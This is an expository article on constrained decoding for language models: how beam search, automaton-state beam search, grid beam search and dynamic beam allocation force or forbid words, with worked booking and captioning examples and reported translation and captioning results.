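# Forcing and forbidding words in generated text: how constrained decoding works and what it guarantees

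## How a language model produces text and what it means to constrain its words

Constrained decoding is a family of methods for making a language model's output include or exclude certain words. A language model produces text one small unit at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next unit. Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text. Constrained decoding changes only this procedure, so the model does not need to be retrained.

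A booking assistant shows why someone might want to constrain a model's words. In *Control-DAG*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) worked on systems that turn structured data into sentences. One input was a request to confirm a table for two at Baan Thai House & Wine Bar in San Francisco, at 11:30 am on March 1st, with the name, city, time and date marked for exact copying. One decoding method produced "Booking a table for 2 on March 1st at 11:30 am", then repeated the date and time and left out the restaurant. On another input, which called for a song by Rihanna, the same method produced the non-word "Performhanna". Suppose the assistant must state the restaurant's name and the time, and may use only known words.

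### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model produces text in tokens, and a token is often only a piece of a word. Whole words would make poor units because no list of them is complete. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains that the number of distinct words keeps growing as the body of text grows, and that names and technical terms account for much of the growth. Most models therefore use subwords.

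A common way to find them is byte pair encoding, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted from data compression. The algorithm starts from single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text, merges it into a new symbol, and repeats this a fixed number of times. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words stay in pieces. In a toy example with merges learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the unseen word "lower" becomes "low" plus "er". Vocabulary sizes vary widely. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 32,768 tokens for Mistral Large 2 and 200,019 for gpt-oss.

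Subwords let a model spell a restaurant name that never occurred in its training data. They also let it combine valid tokens into nonsense such as "Performhanna". The same text can also have several tokenisations. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) gives the example of "foo", which may be a single token or "f" followed by "oo". A rule about words must therefore be translated into a rule about tokens, and much of the engineering in this field goes into that translation.

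For the probabilities themselves, take an example from a later draft of the same textbook, where Jurafsky and Martin (2026) shrink the vocabulary to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each candidate: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function named softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The decoding procedure picks one token, appends it to the text, and the model computes a fresh distribution for the next position. The probability of a whole output *y* of *T* tokens, given an input *x*, is the product of the probabilities along the way:

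$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position *t*.

### Greedy choice, sampling and beam search

The simplest procedure is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, in this case "all". Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" is chosen with probability 0.44. Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax makes sampling more or less random. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59. Jurafsky and Martin note that sampling is the usual choice for large language models because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive.

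Neither procedure looks for the most probable *whole* text. Choosing the most probable first token can leave only continuations that are fairly improbable. Scoring every possible text would find the most probable one, but Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, point out that the number of possible texts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. For a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens and a sentence of 20 tokens, that is about 10⁹⁰.

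Beam search compromises by keeping a small, fixed number of hypotheses, which are partial outputs it is still extending. This number is called the beam width. At each step, the search extends every hypothesis by every token, scores the results and keeps only the best few.

Here are two steps for the booking assistant, with invented numbers and with whole words as tokens. Suppose the first token can be "Your" (probability 0.5), "A" (0.4) or "Baan" (0.1). These are all the two-token openings:

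| First token | Second token | Product |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.4) | table (0.9) | 0.36 |
| Your (0.5) | table (0.4) | 0.20 |
| Your (0.5) | booking (0.35) | 0.175 |
| Your (0.5) | reservation (0.25) | 0.125 |
| Baan (0.1) | Thai (1.0) | 0.10 |
| A (0.4) | booking (0.1) | 0.04 |

With a beam width of 2, the first step keeps "Your" and "A" and drops "Baan". The second step scores the five extensions of those two and keeps "A table" (0.36) and "Your table" (0.20). Greedy decoding would have gone from "Your" to "Your table" and missed the better opening. (Real software adds logarithms instead of multiplying, since long products become too small for a computer to store accurately; the ranking is the same.)

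But the search has dropped the opening with the restaurant's name, "Baan Thai", because it was less probable than the openings it kept. The beam would have to hold five hypotheses to keep "Baan Thai" for even two steps. The name could still appear later in the sentence, but ordinary beam search does nothing to make that happen.

### Lexical, negative and vocabulary constraints

A lexical constraint requires a given word or phrase to appear in the output. Hokamp and Liu define it as a sequence of tokens that must occur anywhere in the text. The booking assistant has two such constraints, "Baan Thai House & Wine Bar" and "11:30 am". A negative constraint forbids a given word or phrase, such as the name of a rival restaurant. A vocabulary constraint requires every word of the output to come from an allowed list. Any word not on the list is an out-of-vocabulary word, whether it is a real word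 that someone left out or an accident such as "Performhanna".

These demands can conflict. "Baan" is not in an English dictionary, so no text can both name the restaurant and use only dictionary words. Chen and colleagues avoid this by adding the names in each input to that input's list of allowed words.

Constraints also differ in when a violation can be detected. A procedure can reject a partial text as soon as it contains a forbidden phrase or an unlisted word, because no continuation can repair it. A missing required phrase, however, could still appear at any point before the text ends. This is the main reason forcing words is harder than forbidding them. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) observe in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* that commercial interfaces often let users ban tokens or lower their scores, while making a model output a specific word takes more work.

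Any of these constraints can be hard or soft. A hard constraint rules out every output that breaks it, and a soft one only makes such outputs less likely. In *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, Gârbacea and Mei (2022) describe a hard constraint as a yes-or-no test on the output and a soft one as a matter of degree. They warn that with soft constraints, some of the requested words are likely to be missing from the output.

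Suppose "all" is unwelcome in the four-word example. Subtracting 5 from its logit cuts its probability from 0.44 to about 0.005. This is a soft constraint, because "all" still comes out about once in 190 draws. No finite subtraction would bring the probability to zero, because *e* raised to any power is positive. A mask does so by listing the tokens permitted at each step and giving all others probability zero. The permitted tokens' probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1, here 0.59 for "the", 0.26 for "your" and 0.15 for "that". An instruction in the prompt ("always give the restaurant's name") is also soft, however well a model follows it. Chen and colleagues argue that this is not good enough for a deployed system, where even a small error rate produces an intolerable number of misleading replies.

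The need to constrain a model's words arose in several fields at about the same time. Translation customers wanted their own terminology in the output. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search*, wanted captions to name objects that an image tagger had found but that were missing from the captioning model's training captions. Dialogue systems had to repeat names, times and phone numbers exactly.

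### Automata: writing a constraint down exactly

To enforce "contains 11:30 am" while generating text, a program must track the text's progress toward meeting this constraint. The standard tool is a finite-state automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence and accepts or rejects it. The automaton begins in a start state, and each symbol it reads moves it along an edge to another state or back to the same one. It accepts the sequence if it is in an accepting state when the sequence ends.

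Three states are enough for the booking time if "11:30" and "am" each count as one token. State 0 is the start, and state 2 is the only accepting state.

| State | What it records | Next, on "11:30" | Next, on "am" | Next, on any other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no part of the phrase is under way | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | the last token was "11:30" | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | the full phrase has appeared | 2 | 2 | 2 |

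The machine accepts "see you at 11:30 am on March 1st" because it stays in state 0 for three tokens, moves to 1 and then to 2, and remains there. It rejects "a table at 11:30 on March 1st" because it reaches state 1 but returns to 0 at "on". The machine stores only one number, its current state, however long the text is. Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states turns it into a negative constraint, which accepts exactly the texts that don't contain the phrase.

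A regular expression is a compact notation that avoids the need to draw such a table by hand for every booking. In `.*(11:30 am).*` the dot stands for any symbol and the star for any number of repetitions, including none, so the pattern matches any sequence that contains the phrase. Chen and colleagues write each of their lexical constraints in this form. A vocabulary constraint joins the allowed words with "or" and applies a star to the whole group. Regular expressions, in their mathematical definition, describe exactly the same sets of sequences as finite-state automata, and software converts the first into the second automatically. Koo and colleagues also convert an automaton that reads characters into one that reads a particular model's tokens, which deals with the many ways of splitting the same text.

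The assistant has to meet more than one constraint, which it can do by intersecting their automata. The intersection of several automata is an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that all of them accept. It runs the automata side by side on the same text and treats each combination of their states as a single state, which is accepting only if every component is. The name "Baan Thai House & Wine Bar" has six parts, counting the ampersand, so its automaton needs seven states. The automaton for the time has three, so there are at most 7 × 3 = 21 combinations. The vocabulary constraint can be added in the same way. Each addition multiplies the number of possible combinations, which is harmless for two short phrases but becomes a problem when there are many.

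An automaton describes complete sequences, regardless of the order in which a model fills them in. Automata can therefore also constrain models that do not write from left to right, such as the text-generating diffusion models in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026).

### Why the two obvious methods fail

One could let the model write freely and check the finished text. With sampling, the assistant would discard every reply that lacks the name or the time and try again. If one reply in 10,000 passes, it writes 10,000 replies on average to get one, and Welleck and colleagues note that the loop is not guaranteed to end. For beam search, Anderson and colleagues observe that when only improbable texts meet the constraint, the beam would probably have to be infeasibly large to keep any of them until the final check. In the table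 of openings, for example, "Baan Thai" is in fifth place after two tokens.

The opposite method applies the test at every step and discards each hypothesis that fails. This does not work for a lexical constraint, because after one token no hypothesis contains both "Baan Thai House & Wine Bar" and "11:30 am", and the first check discards them all. Step-by-step checking works where a program can verify the constraint incrementally, which *SKIM* (2026) describes as typical of structured output such as text that must follow a formal grammar.

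A less strict test, and the right one, is whether a partial text can still be extended to meet the constraint. But every partial text passes this test when the constraint is lexical and length is unlimited. A mask built on it would forbid only the end-of-text token until the required phrases had appeared, so the model could keep generating text without ever naming the restaurant.

So the search has to keep hypotheses that have made progress towards the required phrases, even when hypotheses that have made none are more probable. Anderson and colleagues keep a separate beam for each automaton state, while Hokamp and Liu's grid beam search groups hypotheses by how many required tokens they already contain.

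The term "constrained beam search" has several meanings. Broadly, it is any beam search that returns only outputs meeting a hard constraint. Anderson and colleagues gave the name to their 2016 algorithm, and Gârbacea and Mei use it only for that algorithm, for which "automaton-state beam search" is a clearer name. Chen and colleagues use it for a family of later, faster methods that work differently. A figure for the speed or quality of "constrained beam search" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which algorithm produced it.

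## Forcing required words by tracking which have appeared

Anderson and colleagues give each automaton state its own beam, so a hypothesis competes only with others in the same state. "Baan Thai" no longer has to beat "A table", as it did in the single beam above.

### One beam per state

The algorithm works with any finite-state automaton that accepts exactly the texts meeting the constraint. The automaton's transition function δ(*r*, *w*) gives the state it moves to when it reads the word *w* in state *r*. Each state *s* has a beam $B(s)$ that holds at most *b* hypotheses. At every step the program extends each hypothesis in each beam by each word of the vocabulary *V*, and the transition function decides which beam an extension may join. For state *s* at step *t*, the set of candidates is

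$$C_t(s) = \{\, hw : \delta(r, w) = s \text{ for some state } r \text{ with } h \in B_{t-1}(r) \,\}$$

Here $B_{t-1}(r)$ is the beam of state *r* after the previous step, *w* is any word in *V*, and *hw* is the hypothesis *h* extended by *w*. The program searches all the beams for pairs of a hypothesis and a next word that would put the automaton in state *s*, and keeps the *b* most probable pairs as the new beam for *s*. With a one-state automaton, this is ordinary beam search.

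At the start, the beam of the start state holds the empty text and all other beams are empty. The search stops when the beam of an accepting state contains a finished text that is more probable than every unfinished hypothesis in any beam. Each further word multiplies a hypothesis's probability by at most 1, so no unfinished hypothesis can become more probable than that text. The search returns only texts from the beams of accepting states, and these all meet the constraint because the automaton reaches an accepting state only on texts that do. The answer is not necessarily the most probable text that meets the constraint, because a beam might have discarded a hypothesis that led to a more probable one.

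### The chair and the desk

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a caption that must contain "chair" or "chairs" and also "desk" or "table". Four states are enough:

| State | What has appeared | Next, on "chair" or "chairs" | Next, on "desk" or "table" | Next, on any other word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | neither | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | a chair word only | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | a desk word only | 3 | 2 | 2 |
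| 3 | both (accepting) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The following trace uses invented probabilities and a beam width of 1, so each state keeps a single hypothesis.

| Step | Beam 0 | Beam 1 | Beam 2 | Beam 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a (0.6) | chairs (0.02) | table (0.01) | empty |
| 2 | a room (0.30) | a chair (0.06) | a desk (0.03) | table chairs (0.0001) |
| 3 | a room with (0.18) | a chair at (0.024) | a desk with (0.015) | a desk chair (0.003) |
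| 4 | a room with a (0.09) | a chair at a (0.0168) | a desk with a (0.009) | a desk chair in (0.0009) |
| 5 | a room with a window (0.018) | a room with a chair (0.0045) | a room with a table (0.0072) | a chair at a desk (0.0084) |
| 6 | a room with a window, finished (0.0126) | a room with a chair, finished (0.00225) | a room with a table and (0.00288) | a chair at a desk, finished (0.00504) |

At step 1, Beam 3 stays empty because no single word meets both requirements. At step 2, the hypothesis "a" has useful extensions for three beams. "A chair" goes to Beam 1, where it is compared with "chairs around" (0.006) rather than "a room". "A room" is five times as probable as "a chair" and would have eliminated it from a single beam of width 1.

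Beam 3 first fills with the nonsense "table chairs", whose only competitor is "chairs table" (0.00002). Better text soon replaces it. At step 3, adding "chair" to "a desk" moves that hypothesis from Beam 2 to Beam 3. At step 5, adding "desk" (probability 0.5) to "a chair at a" moves that hypothesis from Beam 1 to Beam 3, where it beats "a desk with a chair" (0.0027). Hypotheses can also leave Beam 0 late. "A room with a" contains no required word after four steps, but its extensions then take over both Beam 1 and Beam 2.

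At step 6, the search finishes "a chair at a desk", which has a probability of 0.00504. It then stops, because the best unfinished hypothesis in any beam, "a room with a table and", has a probability of only 0.00288. An unconstrained search would have returned "a room with a window", which is more probable, but the constrained search cannot return an answer from the beam that holds it.

### Why each requirement doubles the number of states

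The automaton has to record *which* requirements the text has met so far. Each of *m* independent requirements is either met or unmet, so the automaton needs a state for each of the 2^*m* combinations.

No automaton can use fewer states, because each combination of met requirements needs its own. Suppose two partial texts have met different sets of requirements; for example, one contains a chair word and the other doesn't. If we append to both a word for every requirement except the chair, the first text meets the whole constraint and the second does not. An automaton that was in the same state after both partial texts would have to accept both or reject both, and either would be an error.

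Four requirements therefore take 16 states and ten take 1,024. In *Partially-Supervised Image Captioning*, Anderson, Gould and Johnson (2018) calculate the computation for the search by multiplying the number of states, the beam width and the computation for generating one sequence. With their beam width of 5, four requirements mean up to 80 hypotheses at each step and ten mean up to 5,120, against 5 for ordinary beam search. The 2016 experiments never needed more than four requirements. *Story Realization* (2019), which describes a system for turning plot events into sentences, also builds a machine with 2^*n* states for an event of *n* words and gives each state a beam.

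The number of states doubles with each added requirement because the words can appear in any order. If the chair word had to come before the desk word, three states would be enough, and *m* requirements in a fixed order need only *m* + 1. But the best order is rarely known in advance, and choosing it is part of the search's purpose.

Alternative forms of a word add no states, because accepting "chairs" as well as "chair" only adds a second label to an existing edge. Anderson and colleagues looked up all the forms of each required word in WordNet, a lexical database, so that the captioning model could choose between singular and plural, or between "bike" and "biking".

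A phrase adds states only in proportion to its length. As in the booking examples, its automaton needs one more state than the phrase has words, because it only tracks how much of the phrase the text currently ends with. The textbook chapter *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) illustrates this with the string "aaa". An automaton that stores the last two letters works, but one that stores only the length of the current run of a's needs fewer states, the fewest possible for a complete deterministic automaton.

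When several phrases are required, the two effects combine. Each phrase is still missing in half of the 2^*m* combinations, and in each of those it needs extra states for its partial matches. For phrases that have no words in common, with lengths $L_1$ to $L_m$, the total is

$$2^m + 2^{m-1} \sum_{i=1}^{m} (L_i - 1)$$

The booking assistant's two phrases are six and two tokens long, so the formula gives 4 + 2 × (5 + 1) = 16 states. This is fewer than the 21 combinations counted earlier, because no text can end partway through both the restaurant's name and the time. The captioning benchmark *nocaps* (Agrawal, Desai and colleagues, 2018) used an automaton that fits the formula. It had eight states for three single words, plus four for each two-word phrase and eight for each three-word phrase, up to 24.

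Subword tokenization complicates this, because a word split into several tokens has to be tracked as a phrase. Its alternative forms may also need separate states, since "ran" and "running" can split into different tokens. Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, ran automaton-state beam search with five required words, each a single token, so 32 states were enough. This method found more probable sentences than the two counting-based searches they compared it with. They left it out of their second experiment, where words could have several forms and forms could have several tokens, because the automata had too many states.

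Nondeterministic automata can avoid some of the exponential growth in the number of states. Such an automaton may have several possible next states for the same word, and it accepts a text if any path through it ends in an accepting state. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) uses these automata to guide random sampling rather than beam search. One of its constraints requires *some* keyword from a list of *k* to occur both before and after a separator word. An ordinary, deterministic automaton needs on the order of 2^*k* states for this, while a nondeterministic one needs only on the order of *k*, because each path can follow a single keyword. But when *all* *m* words on a list must appear, a single path has to check them all, and a version of the argument above shows that even a nondeterministic automaton needs 2^*m* states.

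### Required words outside the model's vocabulary

Anderson and colleagues' captioning model wrote whole words, and its vocabulary lacked some of the words they wanted to force. The search cannot extend a hypothesis with "zebra" if the model assigns no probability to it.

They solved this with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers (vectors) that represent words. A program learns them from large amounts of plain text, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The GloVe embeddings they chose have 300 numbers per word, come from 42 billion tokens of text and cover 1.9 million words. The captioning model received the previous word's GloVe vector as input. To choose the next word, it computed a 300-number vector *v* of its own, and the logit of each word was the dot product of *v* with that word's GloVe vector (the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers).

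In a made-up example with two numbers per vector, *v* is (2, 1) at some point in a caption, and the word vectors are (1.0, 0.5) for "horse", (0.9, 0.6) for "zebra" and (−0.5, 0.8) for "plate". The logits are then 2.5, 2.4 and −0.2. The model learned from its training captions to produce a *v* like this where "horse" would fit. "Zebra" therefore gets about 90% of the probability of "horse" there, although the model never saw "zebra" in a caption.

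Adding a word therefore requires only adding its vector to the table, without retraining the model. This works only because Anderson and colleagues kept the GloVe vectors fixed during training. If training had moved the vector for "horse", the untouched vector for "zebra" would no longer have been in the right position relative to it.

The constraint alone would only ensure that "zebra" appears somewhere. The word's output embedding gives it a higher score where an animal belongs, and its input embedding lets the model continue sensibly afterwards. A subword model can already spell any word, so it doesn't need its vocabulary expanded in this way, but it has to treat many required words as phrases made of several subwords.

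### The captioning experiments

The first test used COCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each. Following an earlier experimental design, Anderson and colleagues removed every training image with a caption that mentioned a bottle, bus, couch, microwave, pizza, racket, suitcase or zebra. This cut the training set from 82,783 images to 70,194. A separate image tagger had learned from the words in the full set of captions, so it could recognise the eight objects. The search then forced the tagger's top one to four tags into each caption.

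The main measure was F1 for mentions of the withheld objects. This score out of 100 combines how often captions that mention such an object are right to do so with how often captions mention one when they should. CIDEr is a broader measure of how much a caption's word sequences overlap with those in human captions of the same image, with more weight given to sequences that are rare across images. "In-domain" images are those whose human captions mention none of the eight objects.

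| Tags forced | F1, withheld objects | CIDEr, images with withheld objects | CIDEr, in-domain images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 57.7 | 93.0 |
| 1 | 27.2 | 68.9 | 93.4 |
| 2 | 38.7 | 75.4 | 92.8 |
| 3 | 48.4 | 77.5 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 54.0 | 77.9 | 86.3 |

Two earlier systems, the Deep Compositional Captioner and the Novel Object Captioner, had F1 scores of 39.8 and 49.1 (later papers list the second as 48.8). The comparison with the Deep Compositional Captioner is more informative because Anderson and colleagues reused its tagger. Using the tags to train a model gave an F1 of 39.8, while using them to constrain a model's output gave 54.0, though the captioning models also differed.

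The method guarantees that the tags appear in the caption, but its F1 was 54.0 because the tagger often missed the object or named a wrong one. Scores ranged from 85.7 for zebras to 16.3 for bottles. Even the same captioning model trained on the full set of captions reached only 59.4.

On images of familiar objects (last column), forcing one or two tags made little difference to CIDEr, but forcing four lowered it by nearly seven points. The share of captions identical to the unconstrained ones fell from 36% with two tags to 3% with four, so the extra tags were changing the model's output far more often. SPICE, another automatic measure, rose slightly on the same images, from 17.6 to 18.0. Forcing the three words that human captioners had used most often for each image removed the loss and raised in-domain CIDEr to 135.5. That figure overstates how well the method works, however, because the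 forced words came from the same captions that CIDEr compares against.

The second test used human judges. Anderson and colleagues took 5,000 images from ImageNet, five from each of its 1,000 categories, and forced the name of the correct category into each caption. Where a category had several names, they ran the search once for each and kept the most probable caption. One image had the unconstrained caption "A close up of a pizza on the ground"; forcing "rock crab" changed it to "A large rock crab sitting on top of a rock". Judges rated 22% of the constrained captions at least as good as a human's, compared with 11% of the unconstrained ones. They rated the other 78% of constrained captions worse than the human caption or equally poor. In direct comparisons, judges preferred the constrained caption in 39% of cases and the unconstrained one in 13%. The forced labels were correct by construction,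 whereas a deployed tagger's labels can be wrong.

In 2016, Anderson and colleagues suggested that it may be better to use image tags during decoding than during training, but their 2018 follow-up weakened that conclusion. It used automaton-state beam search during training. The search produced captions that mentioned at least two of three known labels for an image, and the model then learned from those captions. On validation images, this newer captioning model had an F1 of 26.9 with constraints at decoding time alone, and 63.4 with the new training and ordinary beam search. Combining the new training with constraints at decoding time brought no further gain (62.4). *Learning to Select* (Cagrandi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) reached 75.1 on the same eight objects, using a counting-based search and a component that learned which detected objects were worth mentioning.

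The eight objects were also an easy test. Agrawal and colleagues point out that these objects closely resemble others that stayed in the training captions, as a zebra resembles a horse, which is when borrowed embeddings should work best. Their own benchmark has nearly 400 object types that are rare or absent in the COCO captions. On validation images containing only such objects, forcing detected objects into the captions still raised CIDEr from 31.3 to 66.4, while human captions scored 95.7. On ordinary COCO images, forcing lowered CIDEr from 116.2 to 97.7.

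That gain came without pretrained embeddings. The model had learned its word vectors only from COCO captions, and words missing from those captions started with random vectors. Pretrained representations from the language model ELMo raised the score on unfamiliar objects further, to 71.7, but made almost no difference on images that included familiar ones. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a few occurrences of a word in the training captions are enough to learn how to use it. Pretrained embeddings matter most for words that never appear in those captions.

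## Faster search by counting the required words that have appeared

Automaton-state beam search needs a beam for every combination of required words because it records which of them a text contains. Grid beam search, which Hokamp and Liu designed for machine translation in 2017, records only how many of them the text contains. With ten required words, there are eleven possible counts, from zero to ten, instead of 1,024 combinations.

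### A grid of beams

Grid beam search arranges its beams in columns and rows. Each column is a step of the search, so all hypotheses in a column are equally long. Each row is the number of required tokens that a hypothesis has covered. Every token in a phrase counts separately, so the booking assistant's two phrases, with six and two tokens, need nine rows, numbered 0 to 8. The automaton for the same phrases has 16 states.

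Each hypothesis is either open or closed. A closed hypothesis is partway through a required phrase and can take only that phrase's next token. The search can extend an open hypothesis freely. Three operations produce the candidates for a beam:

- *Generate* extends an open hypothesis with the most probable next tokens. The hypothesis stays in its row.
- *Start* extends an open hypothesis with the first token of a phrase it has not used yet, and moves it up one row.
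- *Continue* extends a closed hypothesis with the next token of its phrase, and also moves it up one row.

The beam then keeps the most probable candidates, whichever operation produced them. Here is one path through the grid, with the restaurant's name shortened to "Baan Thai" so that there are four required tokens:

| Step | Token | Operation | Row | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | generate | 0 | open |
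| 2 | table | generate | 0 | open |
| 3 | at | generate | 0 | open |
| 4 | Baan | start | 1 | closed |
| 5 | Thai | continue | 2 | open |
| 6 | at | generate | 2 | open |
| 7 | 11:30 | start | 3 | closed |
| 8 | am | continue | 4 | open |
| 9 | end of text | generate | 4 | finished |

Starting or continuing a phrase takes no extra computation by the model, because it has already assigned a probability to every token at that position. The program only looks up the probability it needs.

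*Generate* can also produce the first token of a phrase, and Papay and Klinger point out that the same text may then occupy two beams. "A table at Baan" would be in row 0 as free text and in row 1 as the beginning of the restaurant's name. The copy in row 0 can still continue with another word, while the copy in row 1 must continue with "Thai".

The search returns the most probable finished text in the top row. It also stops filling the low rows once too few positions remain for the missing required tokens, so the restaurant's name can't be postponed indefinitely. If the limit is 20 tokens and eight are required, a hypothesis at step 15 must already have covered at least three, because only five positions remain.

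Hokamp and Liu also describe filters for phrases with a gap. To force "ask *someone* out", the program treats "ask" and "out" as two constraints, forbids starting "out" before "ask", and requires at least one generated token in between.

### The first translation experiments

Hokamp and Liu first simulated a translator who corrects a machine translation in several rounds. In each round, the program took a phrase of up to three words that was in the human translation but missing from the machine's, added it to the constraints and translated the sentence again. They measured the results with BLEU, which scores a translation out of 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human reference translation. From English to German, BLEU rose from 18.44 to 27.64, 36.66 and 43.92 over three rounds. For French, it rose from 28.07 to 45.48, and for Portuguese from 15.41 to 35.89.

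Much of this gain was certain in advance, because the program copied up to nine words per sentence from the reference, and BLEU gives a higher score to translations that contain the reference's words. The experiment does show that the models of 2017 could build a sentence around those words.

In a second, better-controlled experiment, Hokamp and Liu automatically extracted a list of terms from about 100,000 translated sentences of software documentation. They kept phrase pairs that occurred at least five times and whose two phrases nearly always appeared together. They then forced the matching terms into translations of 1,000 other segments. For comparison, they inserted the same terms into the unconstrained translations, at random positions or at the beginning.

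| BLEU | German | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary translation | 26.17 | 32.45 | 15.41 |
| Terms at random positions | 25.18 | 31.48 | 18.26 |
| Terms at the beginning | 26.44 | 34.51 | 20.43 |
| Grid beam search | 27.99 | 35.05 | 29.15 |

In French, putting the terms at the front of the sentence raised the score by about 2.1 points, compared with 2.6 for grid beam search, so good placement accounts for little of the improvement. In Portuguese, it raised the score by 5 points, compared with nearly 14 for grid beam search. The terms probably helped the Portuguese model so much because its training data was very unlike software documentation.

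### One fixed beam, divided into banks

In grid beam search, the total number of hypotheses depends on how many tokens are required. It therefore changes from one sentence to the next, which is a practical drawback because graphics processors work best on batches of equal size. Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, still counted the required tokens each hypothesis had covered, but fixed the total number of hypotheses. Their method, dynamic beam allocation, divides a single beam of *k* slots among "banks" at each step. Bank 0 holds hypotheses that have covered no required token, bank 1 those that have covered one, and so on.

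Dynamic beam allocation draws its candidates from three sources:

1. the *k* most probable extensions of all hypotheses together;
2. each hypothesis extended by each required token that it could take next;
3. each hypothesis extended by its own most probable token.

The second source ensures progress toward the constraints. The third gives hypotheses that already contain improbable required words a chance to continue naturally.

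Each bank then receives an equal share of the slots, and any left over go to the bank for hypotheses that contain all the required words. If a bank has more slots than candidates, its extra slots go to the nearest bank with more candidates than slots.

For example, a beam might have five slots and four required words, "ball", "dog", "mouth" and "run", each a single token. There are five banks, so each starts with one slot. At step 1 the only hypothesis is the empty text. If its five most probable first tokens include none of the required words, those five are candidates for bank 0, and the four required words are candidates for bank 1. Banks 2, 3 and 4 have no candidates, so their three slots go to bank 1, the nearest bank that has some. The beam then holds the most probable first token, perhaps "A", and the four required words, each as a separate one-word text.

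Applying the same rules for three more steps, again supposing that free text never happens to include a required word, gives these allocations:

| Step | Bank 0 | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 | Bank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first text to reach bank 4 is just the four words in some order, like "table chairs" in the earlier example. Better text can replace it later, but from step 4 onwards each bank has room for only one hypothesis. If there are more required tokens than slots, some banks stay empty.

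A hypothesis cannot take the end-of-text token until it has covered every required token. If a hypothesis begins a required phrase but then takes a different token, as in "11:30 on", the program "unwinds" the phrase by marking its tokens as missing again, which returns the hypothesis to a lower bank. Grid beam search doesn't need this rule because a closed hypothesis can't abandon its phrase.

### Better translations that the model scores lower

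Post and Vilar tested the method on 2,737 news sentences, translating from English to German with a beam of 10. They forced words chosen at random from each reference translation. Only about 18% of these words were in the model's unconstrained translations.

| Forced from the reference | BLEU |
|---|---|
| nothing | 24.5 |
| one word | 25.5 |
| two words | 26.7 |
| three words | 26.9 |
| four words | 26.0 |
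| one four-word phrase | 35.0 |

BLEU went up, but the model's own score for the translations went down, and it fell further with each added word. In an example from the other direction, German to English, the model mistranslated a reported rumour as "One should have been a high-ranking member from Berlin", with an average log-probability of −0.217 per word. Forcing the phrase "is said to" produced exactly the reference translation, but with a score of −0.551. The model gave the correct sentence a lower score than the wrong one, so the search had not missed it by accident.

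A constrained search that finds more probable sentences is a better search, but the model's probability is an imperfect guide to sentence quality.

The gains also depended on where the required words came from. Post and Vilar tried choosing the forced phrases automatically from a table of phrase translations, and found no improvement on standard test sets. Automatic term lists had helped in Hokamp and Liu's experiment, where the text and the terms came from the same specialised field.

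Small beams reduce translation quality. With a beam of 5, the method still placed all the words, but BLEU with four random words fell below that of unconstrained translation. The four words averaged 5.4 tokens after subword splitting, so there were often more banks than beam slots. A four-word phrase had just as many tokens but did not cause this drop, because its order is fixed and the search does not also have to find a good order for the words.

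Pruning can do similar damage. To save time, translation software often drops hypotheses whose log-probability is too far below that of the best finished one. With four random words required, BLEU was 23.7 at a margin of 3, which a well-known Google system used, and 26.0 at a margin of 20, which is the score in the table. Hypotheses with forced words tend to have low probability halfway through, so a strict cut-off removes some whose probability would have recovered.

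### Sorting and tries

The first implementation of dynamic beam allocation used a fixed beam but still handled constraints one sentence at a time. In *Improved Lexically Constrained Decoding for Translation and Monolingual Rewriting*, Hu, Khayrallah and colleagues (2019) replaced this procedure with a sort that a graphics processor can run for many sentences at once. The program puts all candidates into one table, groups them by sentence and by the number of required tokens still missing, and ranks each group from most to least probable. It then sorts each sentence's candidates by rank and keeps the first *k*, so the beam takes the best candidate from every group, then the second best from every group, until it is full.

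This rule can divide the slots differently from the original one. In step 1 of the example above, the five candidates without a required word would get two or three of the five slots, and the four candidates with one would get the rest. Under the original rule, the first group gets one slot and the second gets four.

The same work fixed two errors in how phrases were tracked. Suppose the output must contain "a horse" and "a cow". After "a", the old program had to pick one of the two phrases to track. If it picked "a horse" and the next word was "cow", it reset the phrase and did not count "a cow" as complete. The other error involved overlapping phrases, such as "a small bird" and "small cat". If the output contained "a small cat", the program was still tracking the first phrase when the second began, so it missed the second. In both cases the search would then have had to generate a phrase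 that the output already contained.

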